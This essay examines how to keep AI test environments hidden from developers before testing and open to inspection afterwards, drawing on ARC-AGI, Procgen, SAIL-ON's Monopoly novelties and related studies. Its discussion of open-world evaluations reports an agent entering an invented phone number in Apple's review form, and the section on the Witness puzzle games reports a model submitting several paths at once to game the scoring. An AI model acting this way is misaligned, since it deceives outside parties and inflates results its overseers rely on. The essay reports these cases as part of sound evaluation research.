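# Keeping AI developers ignorant of a test environment before testing, and letting them inspect all its data afterwards

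## Why developers must not see the test world first but must see it later

Researchers usually measure an AI system on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. The score is a fair guide to how the system does on those tasks, but it predicts poorly how the system would cope with a situation nobody prepared it for. To measure that, an evaluator (the people or organisation that prepares and runs the test) puts the system in a test world, an environment with its own rules, contents, tasks and scoring that should be new to the system. The evaluator also keeps the world secret from the developer (the people or organisation that built the system), because a developer who knows the test can build much or all of the solution into the system beforehand.

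Developers improve their systems by finding out where and why those systems failed, and they cannot diagnose a failure if the test world stays secret. One solution is to tell developers nothing about the world before the test and let them inspect all of it afterwards.

### The trap of developers' experience

That rule appears in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, a short paper by Xu and Ren (2022) from Peking University. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can take on tasks of any kind instead of the few its makers had in mind. Xu and Ren think that every familiar way of testing for it has the same difficulty, which they call the trap of developers' experience.

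1. A test of general intelligence has to pose problems unknown to both the system and its developers.
2. A developer who runs and debugs a system on a problem gets to know the problem.
3. A developer who knows a problem can build a solution to it into the system, and that solution may work nowhere else.
4. Success on a known problem may therefore be the developer's work, and the problem no longer serves as a test of generality.
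5. A problem that developers never see, even after the test, gives them almost nothing to analyse and so hardly advances research.

Developers learn little from a test problem that stays hidden, but once it is revealed, it no longer tests what it was meant to test. They must therefore be ignorant of the test world before the test and able to inspect it afterwards. These requirements are compatible because they apply at different times, but together they mean that each test needs a new world. The new world must also be different enough that knowledge of the old one gives developers little help.

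The history of AI supports the argument somewhat. Xu and Ren quote the AGI researcher Pei Wang, who pointed out in 2010 that the field's founders had chosen theorem proving and game playing in the hope of finding general methods, but the resulting techniques had not carried over well to other areas. Xu and Ren see the same weakness in image recognition and the board game Go. Both are closed, meaning human developers can work through the problems one at a time.

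Step 4 establishes less than it may seem to. A system that succeeds on a problem its developer has studied might still have solved it by general means, but the evaluator can't tell, because the score could reflect either the system's cleverness or the developer's. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark of grid puzzles, similarly says that the scores of systems with extensive task-specific knowledge measure "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

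Step 5 is more doubtful, and it can be checked against the history of the ARC-AGI benchmark. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) reports that the original collection held 1,000 puzzles. The organisers published 800 and kept 200 in two private sets so that neither the systems nor their programmers could optimise for them. Research did advance on a hidden test, since the best score on one private set, which was reused across competitions, rose from 21% in 2020 to 30% in the contests of 2022 and 2023 and 53.5% in 2024.

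But the competitors had 800 public puzzles of the same kind to study. Step 5 holds for a hidden problem when no similar problems have been published. Publishing similar problems also lets developers know what kind of task to expect. Pfister and Jud report that some entrants in the 2024 competition trained their systems on large numbers of artificially generated ARC-AGI puzzles, so they had prepared for the private set without ever seeing it. If the organisers had opened each private set after use, developers could have studied real failures, but at one set a year the organisers would have run out of sets in two years.

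There is also direct evidence that developers who see only a test's result can miss what they most need to know. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a single run in which an AI agent had to write a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review. Apple approved the app, which was the criterion of success. Only when the researchers read the logs did they find that the agent had entered an invented phone number in Apple's form, although it had asked them for help with missing credentials in the same run.

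Xu and Ren consider an easier remedy, which is to keep inventing new problems. They reject it because they want an accepted standard for comparing systems over a long period. They instead propose an artificial world that a program can generate in endless variants. They left the formalisation and implementation of this design for later, so they have argued for such a test but have not shown that it works.

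### New to the system, or new to its developer as well

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, drew the underlying distinction in 2019, between system-centric and developer-aware generalisation. System-centric generalisation, the ordinary sense of the word, is a system's ability to handle situations it has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter, because the situations must also be new to the system's developer.

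Suppose a warehouse robot comes upon a wet floor for the first time. It copes because its developer foresaw wet floors and wrote a rule that slows it down when its wheels slip. Now suppose the robot is moved to the hold of a ship, where the floor tilts back and forth, which nobody who worked on it had foreseen. If it still learns to deliver its boxes, that cannot be because the developer foresaw tilting floors.

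Chollet brought the developer in because a system's skill can come from what its makers put in, what it picked up in training, and its own ability to generalise. With unlimited prior knowledge or training data, experimenters can give a system as much skill at a given task as they like, which masks how little it generalises. He also ranked generalisation by its reach. In Xu and Ren's summary, a sorting algorithm has none, because it meets no uncertainty. A system with local generalisation handles one task, or a few, that its developers have defined well. Broad generalisation extends to surprises within a wide family of related tasks, and extreme generalisation to surprises across tasks and domains that nobody listed in advance. Like Chollet, Xu and Ren reserve the word "intelligence" for extreme generalisation, though they put more stress on adapting with too little knowledge and computing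 power.

An evaluator can search the training data for copies of the test, but at best this shows that the test is new to the system, not what the developer's staff have read, been told or guessed. Nobody can audit the staff's knowledge afterwards with much confidence, so the evaluator has to control access to the test beforehand.

However, developers cannot be totally ignorant of the test world. Pfister and Jud cite the No Free Lunch theorems, which show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible optimisation problem. An algorithm outperforms others on some class of problems only because its design fits that class. A developer who wants a system to succeed anywhere must therefore assume something about the worlds it will face, at least that they contain regularities.

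Researchers disagree about how much developers may know in advance. Xu and Ren let developers know how the worlds arise. They reason that the artificial worlds arise in much the same way as the actual one, so a skill built on this knowledge would also be useful in the actual world and would not be cheating. That similarity is a large assumption. Pfister and Jud want developers to know nothing about the worlds in advance, and would even change the laws of physics or the principle of causality from one world to the next. They concede that such worlds would still have something in common, since people have to imagine them and computers have to run them, and that with enough training a system might acquire a skill that fits only what the worlds share. An evaluator who claims that a world was "unknown to the developer" ought to state which facts about it the developer knew.

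### What to hide, from whom and until when

A world generator is a program that produces many test worlds from random numbers. An instance is one test world, whether generated or built by hand. A seed is the number that makes a generator produce a particular instance, so anyone who has both the generator and the seed can rebuild that instance exactly. Material is sealed if the evaluator keeps it from developers until a stated moment. The freeze is the moment after which nobody may change the system under test.

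| What is hidden | From whom | Until when | What a developer could do with it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Developers and system, in the strictest tests; in many tests nobody | The start of the test | Make similar tasks and train on them |
| Rules of the world | Developers and system | The system discovers them during the test; developers read them afterwards | Program the rules in |
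| Generator | Developers, though Xu and Ren would let them know how it works | The end of the last test that uses it | Practise on any number of instances |
| Instance and seed | Developers and system | The system enters at the start of the test; developers see it when testing ends | Solve the instance by hand and store the solution |
| Answers | Developers, system and whoever operates the system | The end of the last run | Store the answers |
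| Scoring | The scoring program from developers and system; the goal from nobody | The end of the last run | Tune the system to the score |

The last row needs a qualification. A system that does not know its goal can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, so the goal must be clear to it by the time the test starts. The evaluator can still withhold the exact program that scores its behaviour. In ARC-AGI, withholding that program would be pointless because the scoring rule is public and simple: every cell of the answer must be correct.

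How long the test world must stay hidden also depends on how many developers take the test. If five developers face the same instance on different days, the evaluator can open it for inspection only after the fifth has finished. Opening it after the first would cause contamination, which happens when knowledge of test material reaches a system or its developers by any route before they are tested on it. That route can be a conversation at a conference as well as a leaked file.

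Some of the ways developers could see a test early are hard to block. In 2024, ARC-AGI's organisers added a "semi-private" set of 100 new puzzles for testing large models that outsiders can reach only through an online interface. An evaluator must send the puzzles to such a model to test it, and Pfister and Jud note that nobody can then guarantee the puzzles stay confidential. A possible remedy is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also provides attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running.

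While the test world is sealed, developers have to trust the evaluator not to alter it secretly. To let them check this later, the evaluator publishes a commitment before the test. This is a hash of the hidden material, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if the material changed. When the seal is lifted, the evaluator releases a record of everything needed to reconstruct the test, including the world, seed, code, system version, actions, observations and scores. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

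### Three meanings of "open world"

Writers on this subject often call their test worlds "open", and they mean at least three different things by it.

Xu and Ren call a world open if its causes and effects change to some extent over time. They picture a world in layers, with fixed causes at the lowest level and shifting ones above, much as particles behave consistently while the weather changes. A solution a developer worked out for last week's conditions may therefore fail this week.

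DARPA, the US military's research agency, uses the word "novelty" for changes that are not announced in advance. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) gives an example from Monopoly. A player must normally own every property of one colour before building houses on any of them. If the expensive Boardwalk changes from blue to lime green, a colour that no other property has, its owner can build there at once. A program that understands the game will exploit this, but one that has only learned which moves usually work may miss it. The program must also react during play, because SAIL-ON does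 not allow it to go offline and retrain.

The rules of this altered Monopoly need not change again, so the game can be open in DARPA's sense without the continual change that Xu and Ren ask for. But DARPA agrees with Xu and Ren that developers should not know the test world in advance. It criticised earlier work in which the same researchers devised the novelty and built the solution, and it required novelty that neither the systems nor their developers could easily predict.

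Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world evaluations" to mean something different, namely long, messy tasks, mostly in real settings with live users, services or platforms. The tasks are few, people may step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, and experts judge the outcome mainly by reading the logs. No single feature is decisive, and surprise is not one of them. Any developer knows the App Store, for example, and the team told the agent that it was being evaluated. These tasks should still be harder to optimise for, since Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for, and theirs are much less precise. But an agent with internet access may look up the answer. Xu and Ren want a test world to change over time, but such change is a problem here because the same evaluation is no longer comparable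 a year later.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) objects that no generator can produce an open world, because whatever it can construct or enumerate is closed by definition. Formally, this is hard to dispute. A generator that runs on a 64-bit seed can produce only a finite list of at most 2<sup>64</sup> instances, about 18 billion billion. But the trap of developers' experience depends on what developers have actually worked out, and nobody will work through a list that long. A long list still gives no protection if the instances are fundamentally alike, for example if one strategy wins in all of them, because a developer who has studied one instance has then in effect studied them all.

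## Generating worlds that cannot be studied in advance

A generator is useful for testing only if knowing some of its worlds helps little with the next one. Xu and Ren sketched a generator, the Artificial Open World, that is meant to have this property. They claim developers may know how it works as long as they do not know the instance the evaluator will use.

### How the Artificial Open World would work

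The generator would build a world in three steps.

1. It places a number of entities in space. Each entity is either positive or negative, and its basic property is its position.
2. It gives the entities causal relations. Every two entities act on each other, and several can combine into a whole that acts on others as if it were a single entity. Repeated combination gives the world a hierarchy.
3. It adds a mind. Some of the entities form the mind's body, and sensors and motors connect the mind to the world.

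The causal relations come from random numbers. Xu and Ren's example is a second-order differential equation, the kind that describes moving bodies in physics, with randomly drawn coefficients. Suppose that two entities have a resting distance, that x is how far they are from it, and that the equation is

x″ + cx′ + kx = 0

where x′ is the rate at which x changes and x″ is the rate at which x′ changes. If the generator draws c = 0 and k = 4, the entities swing back and forth like weights on a spring, once every 3.1 units of time. If it draws c = 0 and k = −4, almost any small displacement grows faster and faster. Xu and Ren would also let the generator draw the form of the equation, so that worlds differ in their kind of law as well as in its numbers.

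The mind's sensors give it only a coarse projection of the entities, much as a retina registers a scene without registering every atom. Its motors move the entities of its body, and these affect the rest of the world. In the simplest version, nothing can destroy the body. Xu and Ren also consider a body that can be destroyed, which would make survival one of the mind's goals.

A problem in this world is a pair of states (s<sub>t</sub>, s′<sub>t</sub>), where s<sub>t</sub> is the current state of the entities and s′<sub>t</sub> is the target state. The agent has to find a series of actions that turns the current state into the target state. There are practically endless pairs, so watching the agent solve one problem doesn't give a developer the solution to the next.

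The agent earns a higher score, S, if it needs fewer observations and less time. The evaluator can also adjust the score for the memory and computation the agent used, then plot dS/dt, the rate at which the score grows. The speed of adaptation, α, is how fast this curve rises in new circumstances, and the level reached, β, is how high it gets. Generalisation, γ, is better the less the curve falls when the world's causes change.

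Suppose one agent reaches 10 points an hour and falls to 7 after a change, while another reaches 14 and falls to 2. The second did better in stable conditions, but the first generalised better. Xu and Ren want to merge α, β and γ into one measure of intelligence but do not specify the function, so their metric cannot yet rank these two agents. They also cannot yet correct the score for targets that the world would have reached without the agent. They regard the measure as a lower bound on intelligence, since a capable agent might choose to do nothing.

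### The four conditions

Xu and Ren set four conditions for such a world, each of which is meant to deny developers some advantage.

| Condition | What it requires | What it is meant to deny the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Knowledge of the actual world need not hold in the artificial one | The chance to program in everyday knowledge, for example about vision |
| Similarity | The artificial world arises in much the same way as the actual world | Any gain from knowing the generator that would be useless elsewhere |
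| Openness | Causes change over time and new problems keep arising | A finished list of problems to solve one by one |
| Asymmetry | Generating a world is easy, but working back to its parameters or structure is hard or impossible | A special-purpose program that reconstructs the instance |

Xu and Ren reconcile independence and similarity, which seem to conflict, by asking for similarity in how the world arises and independence in what it contains. Pfister and Jud go further on independence, arguing that in arbitrary worlds a built-in understanding of causality, for example, could be harmful because an agent would rely on it where it was false.

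Asymmetry is the hardest condition to meet. If a developer knows that every pair of entities obeys the equation above, two readings of x, x′ and x″ usually give two equations for the unknowns c and k, so a few lines of code would uncover the law in nearly every instance. Drawing the form of the equation at random makes this harder but not impossible. The agent has to learn enough about the world's causes to bring about the target states, and a developer's program could in principle infer whatever an agent can infer from its sensors. The design therefore needs worlds that are learnable by a general method but hard to learn with a special-purpose one, and Xu and Ren do not show how to make them.

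Nobody seems to have formalised or implemented the design since Xu and Ren proposed it in 2022. *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) does not provide a fully open world, but it argues that evaluating intelligence requires one, because a partially open world may draw researchers towards problem-specific skills.

Some working systems meet some of the design's requirements. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents a grid world in which an agent gathers materials and crafts a pogo stick. Experimenters can change the layout, the objects, the recipes, and the available actions, their effects and their costs, and can combine these changes freely. Goel and colleagues also point out that novelty is relative to the agent. A flipped layout is new to an agent that assumes a particular floor plan, but may not be new to one that steers by distance sensors. However, NovelGym fails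 the independence condition because everyday knowledge applies to its trees, axes and crafting tables.

### The objection from unlimited practice

The main objection to letting developers know the generator is that they can practise on as many of its worlds as they like. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) raised this objection to CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video games that test agents on newly generated levels. Their level generators were public, so developers could "cheat" by sampling any amount of training data. Chollet also thought that new levels from a known distribution test only local generalisation.

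To show how little intelligence this might take, he described a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest stored one and repeats the stored response. If the stored situations are dense enough, such a table can play any video game. He therefore recommended that a benchmark avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, believes that dense sampling has since undermined the benchmark's first two versions. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The foundation's published evidence is one piece of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into ARC-AGI's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor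 its colour code. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it does not show how much or whether anyone had generated puzzles for the purpose.

Developers also did not need an official generator, because outsiders wrote generators themselves. *ARC-GEN* (2025) compares three program libraries that generate new examples for the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. So an evaluator who keeps a generator secret but releases its worlds after each test gives developers material they can use to write an imitation.

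### How many different worlds a generator makes

Practice is most useful when the test repeats a world the system has already met. Suppose a generator makes N effectively different worlds, meaning that a solution to one does not solve another, and that all are equally likely. A developer practises on m worlds drawn at random. The chance that one practice draw misses a given test world is 1 − 1/N, and the chance that all m draws miss it is (1 − 1/N)<sup>m</sup>. The expected share of test worlds that the system has already met is therefore

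1 − (1 − 1/N)<sup>m</sup>

| Effectively different worlds (N) | Practice worlds (m) | Expected share of test worlds already met |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0% |

If a developer makes as many random practice draws as there are possible worlds, the expected share of test worlds they have already seen is 63% rather than 100%, because some draws repeat earlier ones. If they can practise on a million worlds, the generator needs about 100 million effectively different ones to keep that share down to 1%.

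A 64-bit seed has far more values than that, but many of those values may produce the same world. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) describes experiments in a simple version of MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds. That version had so few possible environments that the researchers added random noise to the agent's observations. The noise changes what the agent perceives but not the route past the obstacles. CoinRun's makers, by contrast, designed its generator so that two seeds never give the same level.

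Levels can be very similar even if no two are identical. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes procedural generation as using a small number of configuration variables to define each level. If one variable sets the colour of the walls, changing it technically creates a new level but usually leaves the agent with the same problem.

The formula also assumes that all worlds are equally likely. Suppose half of all seeds lead to one common world and the other half are spread evenly over 9,999 rare ones. The generator still makes 10,000 different worlds, but a developer who practises on ten random draws can expect 50% of the test to take place in worlds they have already seen. If all worlds were equally likely, the figure would be 0.1%.

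An evaluator can check for this before the test by drawing a sample of worlds and counting matching pairs. In a sample of k worlds drawn from N equally likely ones, the expected number of matching pairs is k(k − 1)/2N. A sample of 1,000 worlds contains 499,500 pairs, so 50 matches would suggest N is about 10,000. If the generator had one very common world, as in the example above, about a quarter of all pairs would match.

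It is hard to decide what counts as a match. As a practical test, the ARC Prize Foundation treats two environments as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test catches near-duplicates but allows considerable overlap. If each separate solution takes 400 lines, the environments fail the test when a joint program takes 400 lines or fewer. They pass if it takes 450 lines, even though the two solutions may share 350 lines.

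### How much practice makes a new world familiar

The overlap formula counts only exact repeats, but a learning system can also use what it learned in similar worlds. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiment on this in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with generated levels, including CoinRun. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards by trial and error. Each agent practised one game for 200 million time steps on a training set of between 100 and 100,000 levels, then played levels it had not seen.

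Agents trained on a small set of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels that always began with the same one. The agents became competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing about the game in general, which became clear when the levels came in random order.

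10,000 levels is a lot to train an agent on, but an evaluator who has published the generator should worry that it is too few, because a program can easily produce that many. Procgen's supply of levels is close to endless, so the expected overlap between practice and test levels is almost zero. Yet after enough practice, agents do about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. A test level can therefore be new in every detail and still require nothing that the agent has not practised.

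Agents need more training levels when the generator is more varied. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2023) reports that 1,000 were enough in MiniGrid tasks, while the more varied Procgen tasks needed over 10,000.

More recent work studies the variety of worlds separately from their number. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal using a laser scanner. They used four map generators: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts assembled from tiles. They trained one control program on each generator and a fifth on all four. Each program trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps, and was then tested on 1,000 maps from each generator. They ran the whole experiment three times, and the table gives the average success rates.

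| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The program trained on scattered obstacles scored 99.5% on new maps of that kind, but its training was almost no use in mazes. An evaluator who tested it only on new seeds from its own generator would have missed this weakness. The program trained on all four generators did best overall, but its 91.5% also comes from generators it had trained on. Jestel and colleagues would have needed a fifth generator, not used in any training, to measure how it handles an unfamiliar kind of map.

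Other recent experiments also suggest that variety matters more than quantity. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026), adding training data from new places improved navigation in unseen places, whereas adding more from the same places had a negligible effect. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a language model trained on 25,000 real programming problems with one trained on 20,000 artificial problems spread over four types of task. The smaller, more varied set led to better results in mathematics, which neither set was meant to teach.

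*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) found steady gains as the number of artificial training apps increased from 240 to 480 and then 969. The test apps were also artificial, so these gains may partly reflect growing familiarity with the generator.

### New levels or new rules

All levels of a Procgen game share the same rules. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how far practice helps when the rules are new as well. It generates puzzle games in which the player draws a path across a grid. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid, and the player has to discover these rules by trying paths. A program writes each candidate rule twice, independently, and compares the two versions on test boards. It also checks that the rule excludes some otherwise valid paths and differs from the rules already in the archive.

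Automatic filters rejected 97% of the generated levels, mainly because random play could solve them or because they had too many solutions, leaving 760 levels. A generator may therefore be able to produce far more worlds than are worth testing on.

Ning and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized language model, by reinforcement learning on 22 public games, with its extended reasoning switched off. They tested it on 17 private games whose rules did not occur in training. Its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4, where 100 means solving the first five levels about as efficiently as human players. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training. A smaller model did not improve even on the training games. Since 22 games is a small training set, a developer with thousands of generated rules might do much better.

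A separate experiment with Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, shows how much the test depends on hiding the rules. The model scored 59.9 on eight public games not used in the training, and 63.6 when given general advice about exploring and testing hypotheses. When given the rules instead, in a text of the same length, it scored 97.8 and solved every level. A developer who knew the rules could have supplied them in the same way, which would have left this model little to work out, even on new boards.

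The games also illustrate the problem with asymmetry, because a world whose rules are hard to guess may still be easy to search. When Opus 5 could run code through an outside tool, its score on the private games rose from 30.6 to 68.1, and in most of the levels it solved, its code searched for or generated the solution. Sometimes the code found the right path by submitting several to the game at once. Excluding the levels where it submitted three or more paths in a turn reduces the score to 55.3. Writing code to solve a level can be part of discovering a rule, so not all of the gain is suspect.

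### Whether practised skill carries over to the actual world

Xu and Ren's reply to the objection relies on their similarity condition, which is supposed to make skill at handling generated worlds useful in the actual world too. Their reply has some merit. Practice on a family of worlds cannot teach an agent the particular laws of the next one. If the generator draws new kinds of law each time, the agent still has to work them out during the test, and learning how to do that may be most of what adaptation is. People also come to new situations with a lifetime's practice in one world.

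There is some evidence that such skills carry over. The model that Ning and colleagues trained gained an average of 4.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks of rule discovery and hypothesis testing, with the clearest gains in decoding ciphers and choosing experiments. The robot program that Jestel and colleagues trained on all four generators worked reliably on a real robot in a cluttered arena, but got stuck in dead ends in a maze-like one. Justesen, Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, trained agents on generated video-game levels, tested them on levels made by people, and found that success depended heavily on the design of the generator. The Artificial Open World has not been built, so it is not yet known how well skills learned in it would carry over.

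Even if a skill carries over perfectly, that shows at most that practice on the generator is worthwhile, not that the agent can handle a kind of world its developer never practised on. Performance can differ greatly between kinds of world, as it did for the program that scored 99.5% among scattered obstacles and 3.3% in mazes. Developers may know the generator if the claim is only that a system can learn the details of a new instance within a familiar family. Their knowledge undermines any claim that the system can handle an unfamiliar kind of world, unless the family is extraordinarily wide.

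Keeping a generator secret deprives developers of a good tool. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) accepts that developers could exploit its openly published test, because secrecy would conflict with the test's purpose as a practical tool. An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and a public generator by publishing one generator for practice and testing on rules that it cannot produce. Similarly, for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unstated goals, the ARC Prize Foundation published 25 environments as a demonstration and kept 110 private, with mechanics that overlap little with the public ones.

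## Having outsiders build the hidden test worlds

If an evaluator wants to test a system on rules that no public generator can produce, someone other than the developer has to write those rules. In SAIL-ON, DARPA's programme on novelty, separate teams did this. For the Monopoly tests, a group at the University of Southern California wrote the simulator, devised the changes to the game and ran the evaluations, while teams at other institutions built the AI players.

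### How the Monopoly tests worked

The group published its simulator, the programs that serve as opponents and an example novelty generator, so developers could practise on altered games as much as they liked. But Kejriwal and Thomas, who describe the set-up, did not reveal the generator that the group used for the tests.

The public examples show how a small change can upset a good strategy. One adds dice. Boardwalk is two squares past Park Place, so a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing there next with two dice, but no chance with three, because the lowest roll is 3. Owning neighbouring properties of one colour therefore brings in less rent, while owning all four railroads still pays well, so a player who notices should move its money to the railroads. Another stretches each of the two tax squares over five squares, so a player may pay tax several times on one trip round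 the board.

The test library held about 45 to 50 novelties in three categories. An attribute novelty changes a property of something familiar, such as Boardwalk's colour. A class novelty adds something, such as a new kind of building besides houses and hotels. A representation novelty changes the game's layout, for example by scrambling the order of the squares.

Each system played a tournament instead of a single game.

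1. The system plays some games of ordinary Monopoly against three of the group's own programs.
2. At a point the developer doesn't know in advance, the evaluator injects a novelty and keeps it until the tournament ends. If the change comes at game 10 of 40, the system plays 9 ordinary games and 31 altered ones.
3. The system sends a signal once it is confident that something has changed.
4. The evaluator compares the share of games the system won before the change, after it, and towards the end, when the system has had time to adapt.

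The ordinary games let the evaluator distinguish a system that plays Monopoly badly from one that copes badly with change. Because luck matters in Monopoly, the evaluator runs several tournaments for each novelty. Some novelties also vary within a tournament. For example, the evaluator might randomly choose whether each game uses three, four or five dice, so the system can't just learn one new number.

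The group occasionally released a few of the novelties it had used, so that developers could study their failures, and ran the next evaluation on novelties it had not revealed. This keeps developers ignorant of the novelties before a test and lets them inspect some afterwards, but it leaves fewer hidden novelties for later tests. If an evaluator starts with 50 novelties and releases 5 after every round, only 25 are still hidden after five rounds. Those may also become easier to guess, because the people who devised them also devised the released ones.

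Secrecy did not remove the need to trust developers. Kejriwal and Thomas write that "an element of good faith is always necessary", because a simulator can accidentally reveal a novelty. For instance, if the data sent to the player suddenly contained an unfamiliar label, a system could report a change without understanding anything about the game. The programme expected developers not to exploit such cues.

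### An outside evaluation with more than 60 novelties

*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports how one of the players, from a team at Tufts and Arizona State universities, did when the outside evaluators tested it. The evaluators told the developers nothing about the novelties, and the developers did not disclose their methods to the evaluators. The evaluators used more than 60 novelties and ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each.

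There were three kinds of novelty, each with three levels of difficulty. An action novelty might let a player stay in jail by choice, an interaction novelty might let players lend each other money, and a relation novelty might require a player to build evenly on every property of a colour group in the same move. A hard action novelty, for example, is available only in particular circumstances, so a system may have to explore to find it.

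Thai and colleagues give win rates relative to a baseline of 65%. The table converts them back into ordinary win rates.

| Novelty | Difficulty | Tournaments with correct detection | Games won before the change | Games won after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Easy | 100% | 92.0% | 98.7% |
| Action | Medium | 100% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Action | Hard | 100% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Interaction | Easy | 100% | 80.8% | 84.8% |
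| Interaction | Medium | 100% | 92.8% | 87.2% |
| Interaction | Hard | 100% | 79.2% | 73.6% |
| Relation | Easy | 100% | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| Relation | Medium | 100% | 86.0% | 79.2% |
| Relation | Hard | 80% | 97.6% | 94.4% |

The system never reported a novelty when there was none. It missed a fifth of the hard relation novelties because it never took the actions that would have revealed them. For example, if a new rule affects only the green properties, which are expensive, a player who never collects all of them won't notice the change.

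The win rate of Thai and colleagues' system fell in five of the nine rows, though never by more than 7 percentage points, so their conclusion that it handles such novelties "perfectly" is too strong. A high win rate after the change is also weak evidence of adaptation, because a good player may keep winning without noticing the change. In the team's own tests, the system won most games even without its novelty-handling component (68% to 76%, depending on the kind of novelty), though the component raised its win rate to between 82% and 90%.

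### What the published categories gave away

The developers didn't know the specific novelties, but they knew roughly what kinds to expect. A SAIL-ON working group sorted novelties into eight levels, which *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. A team with this list can write a detector for each level.

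The Tufts and Arizona State system shows how extensive such preparation can be. It predicts the next state of the game, compares the prediction with what happens, and passes any discrepancy to a set of modules, each of which looks for one type of novelty. Suppose a player with $500 pays the fine to leave jail, which is usually $50. The system predicts that the player will have $450 left, but the player has $477. One module then tries every fine from $1 to $500 and finds that only $23 explains the difference.

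This module can identify a value for the fine that nobody on the team has thought of, but it exists because somebody on the team foresaw that the fine might change. Success here is therefore evidence of generalisation within a family of changes that the developer had anticipated.

Knowing the tournament's format also helps developers, who can have the system treat the opening games as normal and then look for one lasting change. This is much easier than coping with several changes that come and go. An evaluator who wants to test how systems handle wholly unexpected novelty could leave one category off the published list and report the scores on it separately. If a system does well on the listed categories and badly on the unlisted one, its developer probably prepared for the list.

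### ARC-AGI-3's public and withheld games

The ARC Prize Foundation also builds its worlds by hand, but it tests systems from any developer. It set up an in-house game studio for ARC-AGI-3. Designers said that thinking of new environments was often harder than programming them, and each designer worked best when working on three or four at once. Each environment has to differ from existing video games. The foundation keeps each game's informal name secret because it might hint at the goal, and uses a four-character code in public instead.

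The foundation divides its withheld games into semi-private and fully private sets, as it did with the puzzles of the first ARC-AGI. When a company's model takes the test, the company's servers receive the screens of the semi-private games. The fully private games are for self-contained systems, and no developer is meant to see them. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) calls the fully private puzzles of the first ARC-AGI "theoretically free of leakage".

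Although the public games share few mechanics with the private ones, developers can still learn a good deal from them and the accompanying paper. Every game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo command and a command to select a cell. Nothing moves between turns. Each game has at least six levels, the first of which is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Letters, numbers and recognisable pictures never appear. A developer can prepare for all of this without knowing the rules of any private game.

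The scoring rule also matters to developers. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes the benchmark's preview, which had three public and three private games. The preview ranked systems by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. A run could last eight hours at ten actions a second, so a system could take up to 96,000 actions in each private game. This favours programs that search systematically. The full benchmark instead scores systems on how few actions they need compared with people, which penalises blind search.

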